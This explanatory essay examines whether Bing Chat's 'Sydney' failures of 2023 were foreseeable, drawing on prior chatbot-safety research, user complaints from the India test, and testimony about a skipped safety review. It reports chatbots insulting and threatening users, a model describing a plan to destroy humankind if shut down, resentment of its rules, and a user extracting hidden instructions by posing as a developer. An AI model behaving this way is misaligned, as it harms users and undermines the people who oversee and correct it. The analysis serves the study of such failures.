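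The three effects don't fit Sydney well. Insulting a user is an instigator effect, and Dinan and colleagues list "the user feeling insulted" among the short-term harms. But a declaration of love fits none of them, because it isn't offensive, doesn't agree with anything harmful, and isn't expert advice.

Their survey of earlier research cites a finding much closer to Sydney's behaviour. In 2018 Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser found that even when makers had removed offensive material from the training data, chatbots still gave replies that people could read as flirtatious, and sometimes met abuse with "counter-aggression". Flirtation and hostility therefore appeared together in the literature almost five years before Sydney. This is a better warning than the Tay effect, although it takes up one sentence in a long review and concerns replies to abusive users.

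### What Dinan and colleagues tested

Dinan's team also released a set of automatic tests and tried them on five systems: two sizes of Facebook's BlenderBot, OpenAI's GPT-2, Microsoft's DialoGPT (trained on Reddit discussions), and Kuki (an older kind of chatbot that follows hand-written rules). In the test for the Tay effect, each system replied to 180 inputs in each of four settings: pleasant small talk, ordinary tweets, openly offensive messages, and conversations in which people had deliberately goaded a bot. The team checked the replies with a list of bad words, a program from earlier research on unsafe dialogue, and Perspective, a publicly available toxicity scorer. The table gives the percentage of replies that at least one of these three detectors flagged.

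| System | Small talk | Tweets | Offensive messages | Goading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, small | 1.1 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| BlenderBot, large | 2.8 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| DialoGPT | 8.9 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| Kuki | 6.1 | 9.4 | 26.7 | 9.4 |

The numbers are rough because the detectors were poor. On 500 messages labelled by people, the best detector found only about half of the unsafe ones, and the word list found 7%. The program trained on dialogue also flagged "I'm more of a whiskey guy" as unsafe. Even so, every system produced at least three times as many flagged replies to offensive messages as to small talk, and poor detectors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Kuki's worst replies often repeated what the user had typed, and much of Tay's trouble had started the same way.

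To test for the ELIZA effect, the team built 510 sentences such as "women are foolish", pairing different groups with different insults, and tried to measure whether the system agreed. This test worked less well. More than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase it had picked up from Reddit, and then agreed with the insult. Small changes in wording could reverse the answer. The larger BlenderBot replied "I know, right?" to the claim that women are usually foolish, but disagreed when the user wrote "I think women are foolish". Three of the researchers then judged 75 replies by hand and concluded that agreement was a poor measure anyway, since a confused reply to a hateful remark may not be appropriate either.

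They built no test for the impostor effect because they knew of no freely available tool that could recognise an emergency in a conversation with a bot. They suggested that someone build such a tool, and that chatbots then respond to emergencies with a reply experts had written in advance.

These tests all examined single replies. Some inputs included a few earlier messages, but no system had to keep a conversation going, so the tests could not have caught one that went wrong slowly. The team acknowledged this sort of limit, calling the tests initial sanity checks that could find particular errors but never prove there were none.

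Their advice on releasing a chatbot has held up better than their tests. They recommend that developers try it on a small group that resembles the intended audience, limit how many people can use it, give users a way to report problems, and be ready to cut off access if a new kind of harm appears. They also mention that Google, citing safety, declined in 2020 to offer a public demonstration of its chatbot Meena. Microsoft followed some of their advice when it first opened Bing Chat to a limited group.

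Dinan and colleagues also discuss a hypothetical companion chatbot that always tells people what they most want to hear, even if this feeds an addiction, and ask whether the law should treat it like a drug. This has little to do with Sydney, but it fairly describes the worry about GPT-4o that arose almost four years later.

### Longer conversations

In February 2022, a year before Bing Chat's launch, a team at DeepMind, Google's sister company, published a way to find a chatbot's bad replies automatically. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opened with Peter Lee's sentence about the "critical oversight" over Tay, and the team hoped to make such oversights rarer.

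In this method, one language model writes questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a third program judges whether each answer is offensive. The chatbot was a version of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and its standing instructions described it as respectful, polite and inclusive. The team generated half a million questions by having the first model continue a text that began "List of questions to ask someone". The chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%, although only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive.

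The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writer for provoking offensive answers. The share of questions that drew such answers rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" By comparison, questions from people whom earlier researchers had paid to provoke chatbots drew offensive answers 11.7% of the time. A much smaller question-writer, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well as the large one at the basic task, so a company with Microsoft's resources could easily have afforded the method.

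Many of the offensive answers were crude jokes or sexual remarks, some of them about the person asking. Others resemble Sydney's replies. Asked how it felt on first hearing about a project, the chatbot replied that nothing was more humiliating than being unable to answer "the questions of a stupid human". Asked about its hobbies, it said it enjoyed making fun of users for their lack of intelligence. In another answer, it described a plan to destroy humankind if its creators ever shut it down. It sometimes mentioned its instructions while getting around them, and in one case said it wanted to insult the user but thought "my creators might have programmed me against that".

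DeepMind's work counts against Scott's claim, because it found contempt for users, hostility towards humans and resentment of instructions without releasing anything to the public. In Scott's favour, these were isolated answers picked from half a million, and some were obviously jokes. Perez and colleagues did not report a chatbot that declared its love for a user, or one that kept up a second identity from one conversation to the next. Their judging program looked for offensive answers, so it would probably have missed a declaration of love. They warned that outsiders may discover a kind of harm that the testers never thought to look for.

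In the paper's experiment most relevant to Bing Chat, the team had the two models talk to each other for up to 16 turns, eight on each side, and generated 4,000 dialogues with each of four methods. In three of the methods, the questioning model had either instructions to provoke the chatbot or examples of successful provocation to imitate. The fourth was an ordinary friendly chat. With all three kinds of provocation, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. In one of the printed dialogues, the chatbot called the user dumb and threatened to report them to the dean, although the user had been polite.

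The team also found that the more offensive replies a dialogue began with, the more likely the next reply was to be offensive. This held for all four methods. Perez and colleagues wrote that "offensive replies beget offensive replies" and advised developers to stop such dialogues as early as possible.

"Beget" may be too strong, because some of the pattern in the experiment may have come from differences between conversations rather than from one offensive reply leading to another. In an example with invented numbers, half of all conversations are provocative and draw offensive replies 50% of the time, the other half are friendly and draw them 5% of the time, and no reply influences any other. The overall rate is 27.5%. After one offensive reply, the conversation is probably a provocative one, so the chance that the next reply is offensive rises to 46%, and after two it is 50%. There is still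 good reason to think that earlier replies did influence later ones to some extent, because a language model continues the text it is given and a quarrel is easy to continue.

The paper was a good warning in most of the ways that matter. It was public, appeared a year before Bing Chat's launch, identified a trigger, and would have been easy to act on. Microsoft's five-turn cap was a blunter version of the same advice, since it ended good conversations along with bad ones. However, the paper's dialogues stopped after eight replies, whereas Microsoft reported trouble mostly in sessions of 15 or more questions. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the people who decided on the launch had read the paper.

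### A catalogue of harms, and a warning about search

DeepMind had also produced the most thorough list of what could go wrong, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes 21 risks in six areas, from toxic language and leaks of private data to fraud and environmental harm, and marks each one as already observed or only anticipated. One area covers chatbots and lists three risks: people may trust a human-like system too much, a system may exploit that trust to manipulate them or draw out private information, and a system that presents itself as, for example, a female assistant may reinforce stereotypes.

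None of the 21 entries is about a chatbot becoming hostile or professing love over a long conversation. The entry on manipulation comes closest to Sydney's behavior, because a chatbot that tries to talk a man out of his marriage is manipulating him in some sense. But a company worried about manipulation would more likely look for a system that nudged people into buying things than for one that professed love to them. Weidinger and colleagues finished the work in the summer of 2021, left out risks that depend on a specific application, and wrote that they had probably missed some that only time would reveal.

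Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington presented *Situating Search* in March 2022. In it, they objected to a proposal by Google researchers to have a language model answer people's questions directly instead of giving them a list of web pages. Their main objection was that such a model produces fluent text without understanding it and will therefore sometimes make things up. They also argued that people learn by comparing sources and refining what they are looking for, and that a single confident answer takes away the chance to do this.

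Shah and Bender predicted false answers with no indication of where they came from. This was a good warning about the product Microsoft launched eleven months later, but it did not cover the problems that arose in long conversations. They were considering people who want information, and had no particular reason to ask what would happen if someone talked to a search engine about its feelings for two hours.

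### Predictable progress, unpredictable behaviour

Anthropic, which was developing its own language models, made the broadest prediction, also in February 2022. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) argued that developers could forecast a model's average performance but had very little idea what it would do in any particular case.

Scaling laws make part of a language model's performance predictable. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and it falls as the model grows, roughly following the power law L = a × N^(−b). Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b were 0.1, for example, every doubling in size would cut the loss by about 7%, whatever the starting size. Loss also follows a power law in the amount of training data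 and computing power, as long as model size, data and computing power grow together. A company can therefore estimate in advance how much a given investment will reduce the loss.

Ganguli and colleagues found that their models got steadily better at predicting people's film ratings as the models grew. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that a model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised recommendation system, which is too large to be practical.

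Particular abilities improve much less regularly as models grow. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The figure was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Gopher's scores on a broad test of knowledge jumped in a similar way. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the full model scored 60%.

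A model's average performance can improve smoothly with size even when its performance on individual tasks jumps suddenly. For example, each of a thousand tasks might have a threshold size below which models fail it and above which they master it. If the thresholds vary widely, the average score rises steadily as models grow, but it doesn't show which task they will master next. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for a given day than for a season. Some of the abilities that appear suddenly may be harmful, and tests on a smaller model will not reveal them.

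A second difficulty is that users can type anything, including requests for tasks that nobody built the model to do and so nobody would have thought to test. A company had adapted GPT-3 to run a fantasy game called AI Dungeon, and players soon found that with the right inputs it would discuss any subject they liked. To illustrate the problem, the Anthropic team gave its own models descriptions of defendants from Florida and asked whether the defendants would commit another crime, a task the team thought no language model should perform. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial program made for the purpose. It was also biased. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted a new crime about 2.2 times as often for black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times as often for COMPAS.

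The third difficulty is that the output varies even when the request is simple. The team asked a chatbot to say something offensive. It listed offences by other systems, including Watson and Tay, but got the details wrong. When the human asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned the human's authority to ask. A year later, Bing Chat also argued with users when it was wrong, but more severely. The team also found that rude and disrespectful language in general increased with model size, much as Gopher's developers had seen.

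Ganguli and colleagues did not expect any of this to hold companies back, because the average gains were too reliable, the prestige was too attractive, and no industry standards existed for safe release. They gave search engines as an example of a profitable product that could use such models. Their proposed remedies included that developers have people test models in multi-step conversations, pay outsiders to find faults, and publish what they learned about testing.

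The paper is therefore both a warning and an excuse. A developer whose chatbot did something bizarre in 2023 could point to it and say that experts had declared such behavior unpredictable. The excuse also suited Anthropic, which would be releasing models too. But it only covers the details of a failure. A developer that knows its system will do things nobody has thought of can still prepare by testing long conversations, starting with few users and keeping a way to shut the system off. Like the argument Miller's group made about Tay, the paper's warning doesn't help a developer identify which system to worry about. The Anthropic version is more useful because it came with measurements. It also covers models that don't learn from their users, for which Tay's lesson about trolls might have seemed out of date.

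### Lee Luda, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Lee Luda was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It attracted hundreds of thousands of users, but the company withdrew it about three weeks later, in January 2021, after it made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people, among others. Dinan and colleagues cited it alongside Tay as a system that users could manipulate into unsafe replies, and also noted the accusation that it had exposed people's personal information. Scatter Lab had trained it on private messages that people had submitted to the company's relationship-advice app. As a precedent, it mostly repeats Tay. It was designed to be warm, and the scandal was about what it said about other people, so it gave little reason to expect that a chatbot would become hostile to the person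 it was talking to.

BlenderBot 3 was more like Bing Chat because it could search the internet and use the results in its replies. Meta, formerly Facebook, opened it to the American public in August 2022, six months before Bing Chat. Within days, users had got it to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories, claim that Donald Trump was still president and call Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, creepy and manipulative. Meta had made users acknowledge beforehand that the bot was likely to say untrue or offensive things, and it left the demonstration running. The episode showed that a chatbot with access to a search engine can still make false claims and insult the company that made it. The false and offensive replies reported in the news did not include threats against users or declarations of love.

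Galactica, another Meta model, was an assistant for scientists, trained on tens of millions of papers and other scientific texts. Meta put a demonstration online in mid-November 2022 and took it down about three days later, after scientists found that it wrote confident, well-formatted nonsense, including references to papers that did not exist. Galactica was not a conversational companion and had no persona, but its failure supported what Shah and Bender had said about false answers. Microsoft put a language model into a search engine less than three months later.

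ChatGPT was the most recent precedent and the most reassuring. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and within weeks it had many millions of users. They found many false statements and ways around its rules, but it did not become known for threatening people or declaring love for them. In January 2023, a Microsoft manager could reasonably have given ChatGPT's record more weight than a few strange replies from Gopher, as long as Bing Chat behaved like ChatGPT.

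## What Microsoft and OpenAI had been told before Bing Chat's release

Evidence that Microsoft's chatbot did not behave like ChatGPT had been on Microsoft's support forum since November 2022. The public learned only later of further evidence inside Microsoft and OpenAI, from unnamed sources, former OpenAI employees and witnesses at a trial in 2026. Some of these events are much better documented than others, and the best-documented ones have the least to do with Sydney's hostility. Together, they do not establish that everybody told Microsoft what would happen and Microsoft launched anyway.

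### The complaints from India

The programmer Willison (2023) noted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that Gupta's complaint of 23 November 2022 came a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The complaint described a quarrel that began when Gupta told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was better. The chatbot then became "very rude", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen or care, and added the line about being "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called Gupta "either delusional or paranoid", as Mollman reports. Willison quotes another reply that included the sentence "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

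The chatbot also made false claims about Elon Musk, who had recently taken over Twitter. When Gupta cited one of Musk's tweets as evidence, the chatbot dismissed it as a hoax made with a tool for faking tweets. The Decoder thought the error probably came from outdated training data, but that would not explain why the chatbot insulted Gupta for correcting it.

Earlier research had found that chatbots sometimes answered abuse with abuse, but Gupta had provoked this one only mildly, by comparing it unfavorably with a robot. The complaint was therefore a good warning about Sydney's hostility, but it gave little warning of the conversation with Roose, because none of the replies the press quoted from the thread contains a declaration of love or a wish to escape.

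A second user later reported in the thread that they had had access to the chatbot from the second week of December to the first week of January. This user quoted a series of its boasts, ending with "You are human, and I am bot." According to Semafor, the user thought the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". Neither outlet gives the date of this post, so it may have come after the launch on 7 February, though it describes use before then.

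The support agent who replied on the forum wrote that she was not sure she understood, and asked whether this was "a Bing issue". Her confusion is understandable, because Microsoft did not at first tell the public that it had tested the chatbot in India, and it may not have told its support staff either. The thread's title also misspelled the code name "Sydney" as "Sidney", so anyone at Microsoft who searched the forum's titles for the code name would have missed it.

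Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic. The artificial intelligence researcher Gary Marcus wrote that he first suspected a hoax but decided it wasn't one, and the post's date supports his conclusion. Unless somebody altered the post later, a hoaxer in November 2022 would have had to know about an unannounced chatbot and invent a tone that matched what other users encountered three months later. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but Willison links to an archived copy. The evidence for this complaint is good, though nobody outside Microsoft can check it against the company's records of the chat.

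### "Literally zero negative feedback"

After the hostile chats became news, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining" and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reports that he later conceded, after a review of the feedback, that his team seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

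Parakhin's first statement was wrong, since Gupta's complaint had been online for three months. His later statement suggests that he was badly informed rather than lying. It also means that Microsoft was analysing feedback from the tests but had missed at least one detailed complaint on its own website.

Even a true report of no complaints would have been weak evidence that the chatbot was safe, because most people who have a bad experience with a free product stop using it without complaining. If, to use invented numbers, one conversation in 1,000 turned abusive and one abused user in 50 complained, a test with 100,000 conversations would contain 100 abusive ones and produce two complaints. Microsoft could have learned more by reading a sample of the conversations, or at least of the longest ones. It has not said publicly whether it did so before the launch.

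The Decoder claimed in its headline that Microsoft "knew" about the problem, but the forum posts don't establish that. The agent had never heard of the product, so could not have passed on what was wrong with it. Semafor argued that executives could be excused for not reading a few forum threads, but should have known from Tay and Meta's Galactica that chatbots tend to go wrong.

That criticism is fair, but it would apply to any chatbot from any company. A more specific criticism is that Microsoft ran a long trial with real users, as Dinan's team had recommended, but didn't make sure that the users' complaints reached the people building the product. According to Business Today (2023), India was one of the main testing grounds for refining the chatbot.

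### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a formal way to stop a bad release, which Microsoft (2023) described that October in a submission to the British government. The two companies had set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 and had agreed on capability thresholds. A model above a threshold needed a review before its first release or before anyone built it into a product. For each review, staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced risks, including through adversarial tests where appropriate. Microsoft then did its own safety review of the finished product. It said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. The submission does not mention any test in India.

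Eight months later, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had bypassed the board. He had joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He spoke to Roose, the columnist Bing Chat had said it loved, for a New York Times report that the NZ Herald also published.

Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had been told that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

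The part about strange behaviour is the most relevant to whether the failure was foreseeable. If it is true, people at both companies had heard of something like Sydney before the launch, and Gupta's complaint was one sign among several. But Kokotajlo did not claim to have seen the reports, and no other named person has publicly described what was in them.

### Microsoft's denial and its reversal

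Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed Kokotajlo's claims. He told the New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. His mention of a predecessor is puzzling, because Microsoft had told the British government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. The board may have since changed its name or membership.

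Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day as the New York Times report, pointed out that the charge was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times report and that Microsoft denied it. Platformer also acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might have kept him and the other former employees from saying more.

Microsoft soon took back its denial. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 8 August 2024. In the letter, which Senator Warren's office (2024) published, they said Microsoft had at first denied the testing "before reversing course", and they asked whether OpenAI had changed its review process since Microsoft's admission. Their source was the New York Times article of 4 June. The NZ Herald's version of that article contains only the denial, so the Times probably added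 the reversal later.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places Microsoft's confirmation of the test after the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman in April 2026. Microsoft may have confirmed it again then, but Warren and Trahan's letter shows that the company had already changed its position by early August 2024.

### What the New Yorker and the trial added

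Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation described how the news reached OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the safety board. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. As the director Tasha McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

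Madhyamam's summary adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but that its leaders did not hear about the deployment at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from lower down in the company, or if Microsoft asked for OpenAI's view and then went ahead without telling OpenAI's leaders.

Rosie Campbell gave her account under oath on 7 May 2026 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Elon Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. She had worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, later on a team that studied how to prepare for much more powerful systems.

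Campbell told the court that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the model itself did not present a huge risk. But she worried about the precedent, because she thought OpenAI would need safety procedures that people reliably followed once its technology became more powerful.

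Her testimony supports Kokotajlo on the missing approval, but not the claim that OpenAI's safety staff foresaw Sydney and tried to stop it. Staff could worry about a skipped review without predicting that the chatbot would insult its users, and Campbell's remark about the low risk suggests that she did not predict this. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert on nonprofit organisations, made a similar point about procedure, telling the court that "What matters is the process issue."

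Reports of that day in court disagree about which model the witnesses meant. A Business Insider article, which survives as Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, says McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, wrongly claiming that OpenAI's lawyers had said the safety board did not need to review it. But OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023, about a year after Gupta's complaint. Piedmont Exedra reports an allegation that Altman released the Turbo model without a review, but does not mention India. Business Insider therefore seems to have merged two incidents.

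The jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the jurors did not have to decide what happened in India.

It is also doubtful whether a review in 2022 would have prevented anything. If Shaw was right, a similar body examined and approved the technology in early 2023, and Bing Chat still failed. An earlier review would have helped only if the reviewers had tested long conversations or seen complaints like Gupta's.

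### Which model did Gupta talk to?

Nobody has established which model was running when Gupta had the quarrel in November 2022. Bing Chat used GPT-4. GeekWire reported that on the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft said anyone who had tried the new Bing in the previous five weeks had already used an early version of the model.

Microsoft has given different accounts of the model it tested in India. In February 2023 it described Sydney as a feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in late 2020. That sounds like older technology, and it fits what Shaw first said in 2024. But the statement describes what Microsoft was using when the tests began, and the company could have changed the model at any point in the following two years. Its later admission means that it used an early GPT-4 in India for at least some of the time before the safety board approved it.

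Two things suggest that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Kokotajlo said that Bing acted strangely during the unapproved test, and the replies in the forum thread closely resemble Bing's replies from February 2023. Willison thought they showed all of the same misbehaviour. Neither point is conclusive, because an older model with similar instructions might have produced similar text, and no published account connects Gupta's conversation to a particular model.

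Which model Gupta was using affects how seriously Microsoft should have taken the complaint. If it was an early GPT-4, the complaint described nearly the same product that Microsoft launched in February, and the company had little reason to expect better behavior. If it was an older model, Microsoft could reasonably have hoped that a more capable one would be less erratic, but it would still have been wise to check, since Sydney's name and purpose stayed the same.

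### OpenAI's advice to go slower

The warning closest to the actual failure reportedly came from OpenAI. On 13 June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had suggested Microsoft move more slowly in adding OpenAI's technology to Bing. OpenAI's team had pointed out the risk of releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training, and had said it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". The newspaper attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

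The report did not specify what kind of training OpenAI meant. It was probably reinforcement learning based on people's ratings, which OpenAI had already used on ChatGPT, since this affects a chatbot's manner more than its knowledge. If so, OpenAI had identified a cause and a remedy as well as expressing a general worry.

The Journal dated the advice to early 2023, which left Microsoft at most 37 days before the launch event on 7 February. That was enough time to postpone the launch but not to do much more training. Postponing would have been expensive, because Microsoft saw a chance to challenge Google in search. After the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", meaning Google.

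The report may not be fully reliable. Its sources spoke four months after the failure, when Bing Chat's bad replies were well known, so the words "inaccurate" and "bizarre" may partly reflect hindsight. The partners were also rivals, and an account in which Microsoft dismissed OpenAI's good advice favored OpenAI. Their sales staff sometimes pitched to the same customers, and Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder", according to the Journal's report as quoted by the Lokmat Times.

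*Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* reports that Microsoft told TheWrap it did not comment on "rumors or speculation" and that OpenAI did not immediately respond. TheWrap's headline uses the word "ignored", but the Journal reported only that Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft may have considered the advice and decided that a limited release was enough of a precaution.

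OpenAI's part in the decision is also unclear. If a joint body like the later board approved the early GPT-4, then some people at OpenAI agreed to the release while others were urging Microsoft to wait. That is quite possible in a large company, but the Journal's sources apparently did not mention it.

The advice probably existed, because a careful newspaper had more than one source for it and Microsoft avoided denying it. Its exact wording is much less certain. Even in the strongest version, the word "bizarre" could mean anything from odd jokes to threats, so the advice made this general kind of failure foreseeable but did not describe a hostile persona.

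### The ethicists' documents

Microsoft also had warnings from its own staff. In April 2023 the New York Times reported that ethicists and other employees had said in several documents in 2022 that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of modern society.

These warnings were about what a chatbot might do to the public over years, and they are closer to Shah and Bender's argument about search than to Gupta's complaint. They gave Microsoft a reason to worry about false answers, which Bing Chat did produce. None of the passages the newspaper described concerns long conversations, threats or declarations of love, so a manager could have taken every warning seriously and still launched a chatbot with Sydney's personality.

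Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms before the release and built new ways to measure them. In its submission to the British government, Microsoft said that testers had attacked Bing Chat in numerous rounds before the preview, and that others had used it without trying to break it, to see what would go wrong. Microsoft did not publish the testers' findings. They may never have held a conversation long enough for the Sydney persona to appear, or they may have seen it and somebody judged the problem too rare to delay the launch. The second possibility would be worse for Microsoft, but there is no public evidence for it.

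### What was public and what was private

The warnings that outsiders were discussing before the launch, such as DeepMind's finding that offensive replies tend to follow one another, were about chatbots in general. The warnings about Microsoft's chatbot in particular were either on a forum where hardly anyone noticed them or inside the two companies.

| Warning or event | Status before 7 February 2023 | When it became widely known | Quality of the evidence |
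|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta's complaint, November 2022 | Public but unnoticed | February 2023 | Good, though Fortune could not authenticate the replies |
| The second user's complaint | Public but unnoticed, if the user posted it before the launch | February 2023 | Fair, because the date of the post is unclear |
| The ethicists' documents, 2022 | Private | April 2023 | Good that they existed, but they concern other harms |
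| OpenAI's advice, early 2023 | Private | June 2023 | Fair, from unnamed sources |
| The test of GPT-4 in India without approval, 2022 | Private | June 2024 | Good, from Microsoft's reported admission and Campbell's testimony |
| Reports to the safety board that Bing was acting strangely | Private | June 2024 | Weak, from Kokotajlo alone and apparently second-hand |

An outsider could have found Gupta's thread before the launch, but would have needed a reason to search Microsoft's support forum for a chatbot the company had not announced. Microsoft's staff knew the chatbot existed and where they were testing it, and they could have read the thread at any time before the launch.

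## Bing Chat, February 2023: the failure and Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and let a limited group of people use it the same day, while everyone else could join a waiting list. Microsoft (2023) wrote in its announcement that it would extend the preview to millions of people "in the coming weeks" and that it needed real-world feedback to improve its models.

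The first problem was that users tricked the chatbot into printing its hidden instructions, which contained the code name Sydney. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* dates the first report of this to 10 February. On 12 February the chatbot argued with a user about what year it was. Roose had his two-hour conversation with it on the evening of 14 February. On 15 February Microsoft published a post about the chatbot's first week, and Roose interviewed Scott. Roose's column appeared on 16 February. The next day, ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns a session and 50 turns a day.

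Like Roose, a reporter named O'Brien had a strange exchange with Bing Chat. The chatbot compared O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*. O'Brien knew that it could not think or feel but still found the hostility unsettling.

Microsoft began to loosen the cap after four days. It raised the limit to 6 turns a session on 21 February and to 10 on 8 March, according to Digital Trends. The limit reached 20 by the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023), and 30 in June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. By then users had 300 turns a day. By late February, Microsoft had also made the chatbot less forthcoming. Mollman found that it declined to continue a conversation when asked about its feelings or Sydney.

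### Three conversations

*Bing: “I will not harm you unless you harm me first”* (Willison, 2023) reprinted highlights from Reddit of the quarrel of 12 February, which began when a user asked where *Avatar* was showing and explained that they meant the new film. The chatbot replied that this film was not out yet, because its release date was 16 December 2022. When the user asked what the date was, it correctly gave 12 February 2023.

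When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot changed the date, saying that it was February 2022 and that the user would have to wait about ten months. It suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. A few messages later it accused the user of wasting its time and said, "You have not been a good user." It then told the user to apologise, drop the subject or come back "with a better attitude", and provided buttons for the first two options.

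The user was polite throughout. Oddly, the chatbot had the right date but then abandoned it, apparently to stay consistent with its earlier mistake about the film.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got the chatbot to print its instructions by posing as an OpenAI developer, and tweeted about it. He later asked the chatbot what it knew about him, what its honest opinion of him was, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name and for "Bing Chat". It then described his tweets, called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety", and said protecting its rules mattered more. It also warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The reply opens with a greeting that the chatbot was instructed to use only at the start of a conversation, so this was almost certainly its first message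 in that conversation.

Roose's conversation was much longer, with 61 messages from him in the transcript published with his column. For the first 14, the chatbot was cheerful and rather bland, and said it trusted the people who had made its rules. In the 15th, Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of their personality that people hide. In the 16th, he asked the chatbot to describe its own shadow self and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It responded with the speech about wanting to be free, powerful and alive.

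He then pressed it for its darkest fantasies until, in its 28th reply, it told him to go away. He apologised, and it accepted his apology in its next reply. Later he told it that he trusted and liked it. It offered to tell him a secret, and when he agreed, it said in its 44th reply that it was really Sydney and was in love with him.

The transcript shows that the chatbot led up to the declaration gradually, although Roose wrote that it came "out of nowhere". Three replies earlier, the chatbot had asked him whether he liked it, and he had said yes. Its persistence is harder to explain. He tried several times to change the subject, and even a question about programming languages led to a complaint that it did not know "the language of love". When he asked for help with buying a rake, it gave him ordinary shopping advice, but two replies later it was again saying that it wanted his love.

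### How a long conversation drifts

A language model does not remember a conversation in the way a person does. Each time the user sends a message, the developer's software assembles one long text, made up of the hidden instructions, any search results, and everything that both sides have written so far. The model generates a continuation of that text. In symbols, it draws its nth reply, rₙ, from the probabilities

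P(rₙ | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, uₙ)

where s is the instructions and search results, the u's are the user's messages and the other r's are the model's own earlier replies. Those earlier replies are on the right of the bar, among the things the model takes as given. Once it has written something, it has to continue from it, however odd it was.

Suppose the tenth reply is slightly irritable. In the human writing that the model learned from, people who have just lost their temper seldom become cheerful in the next line, so an irritable eleventh reply becomes more likely. The user objects or asks why the chatbot sounds cross, which adds more talk of anger to the text. By the fifteenth reply, the text contains a quarrel, and the model will most likely continue it.

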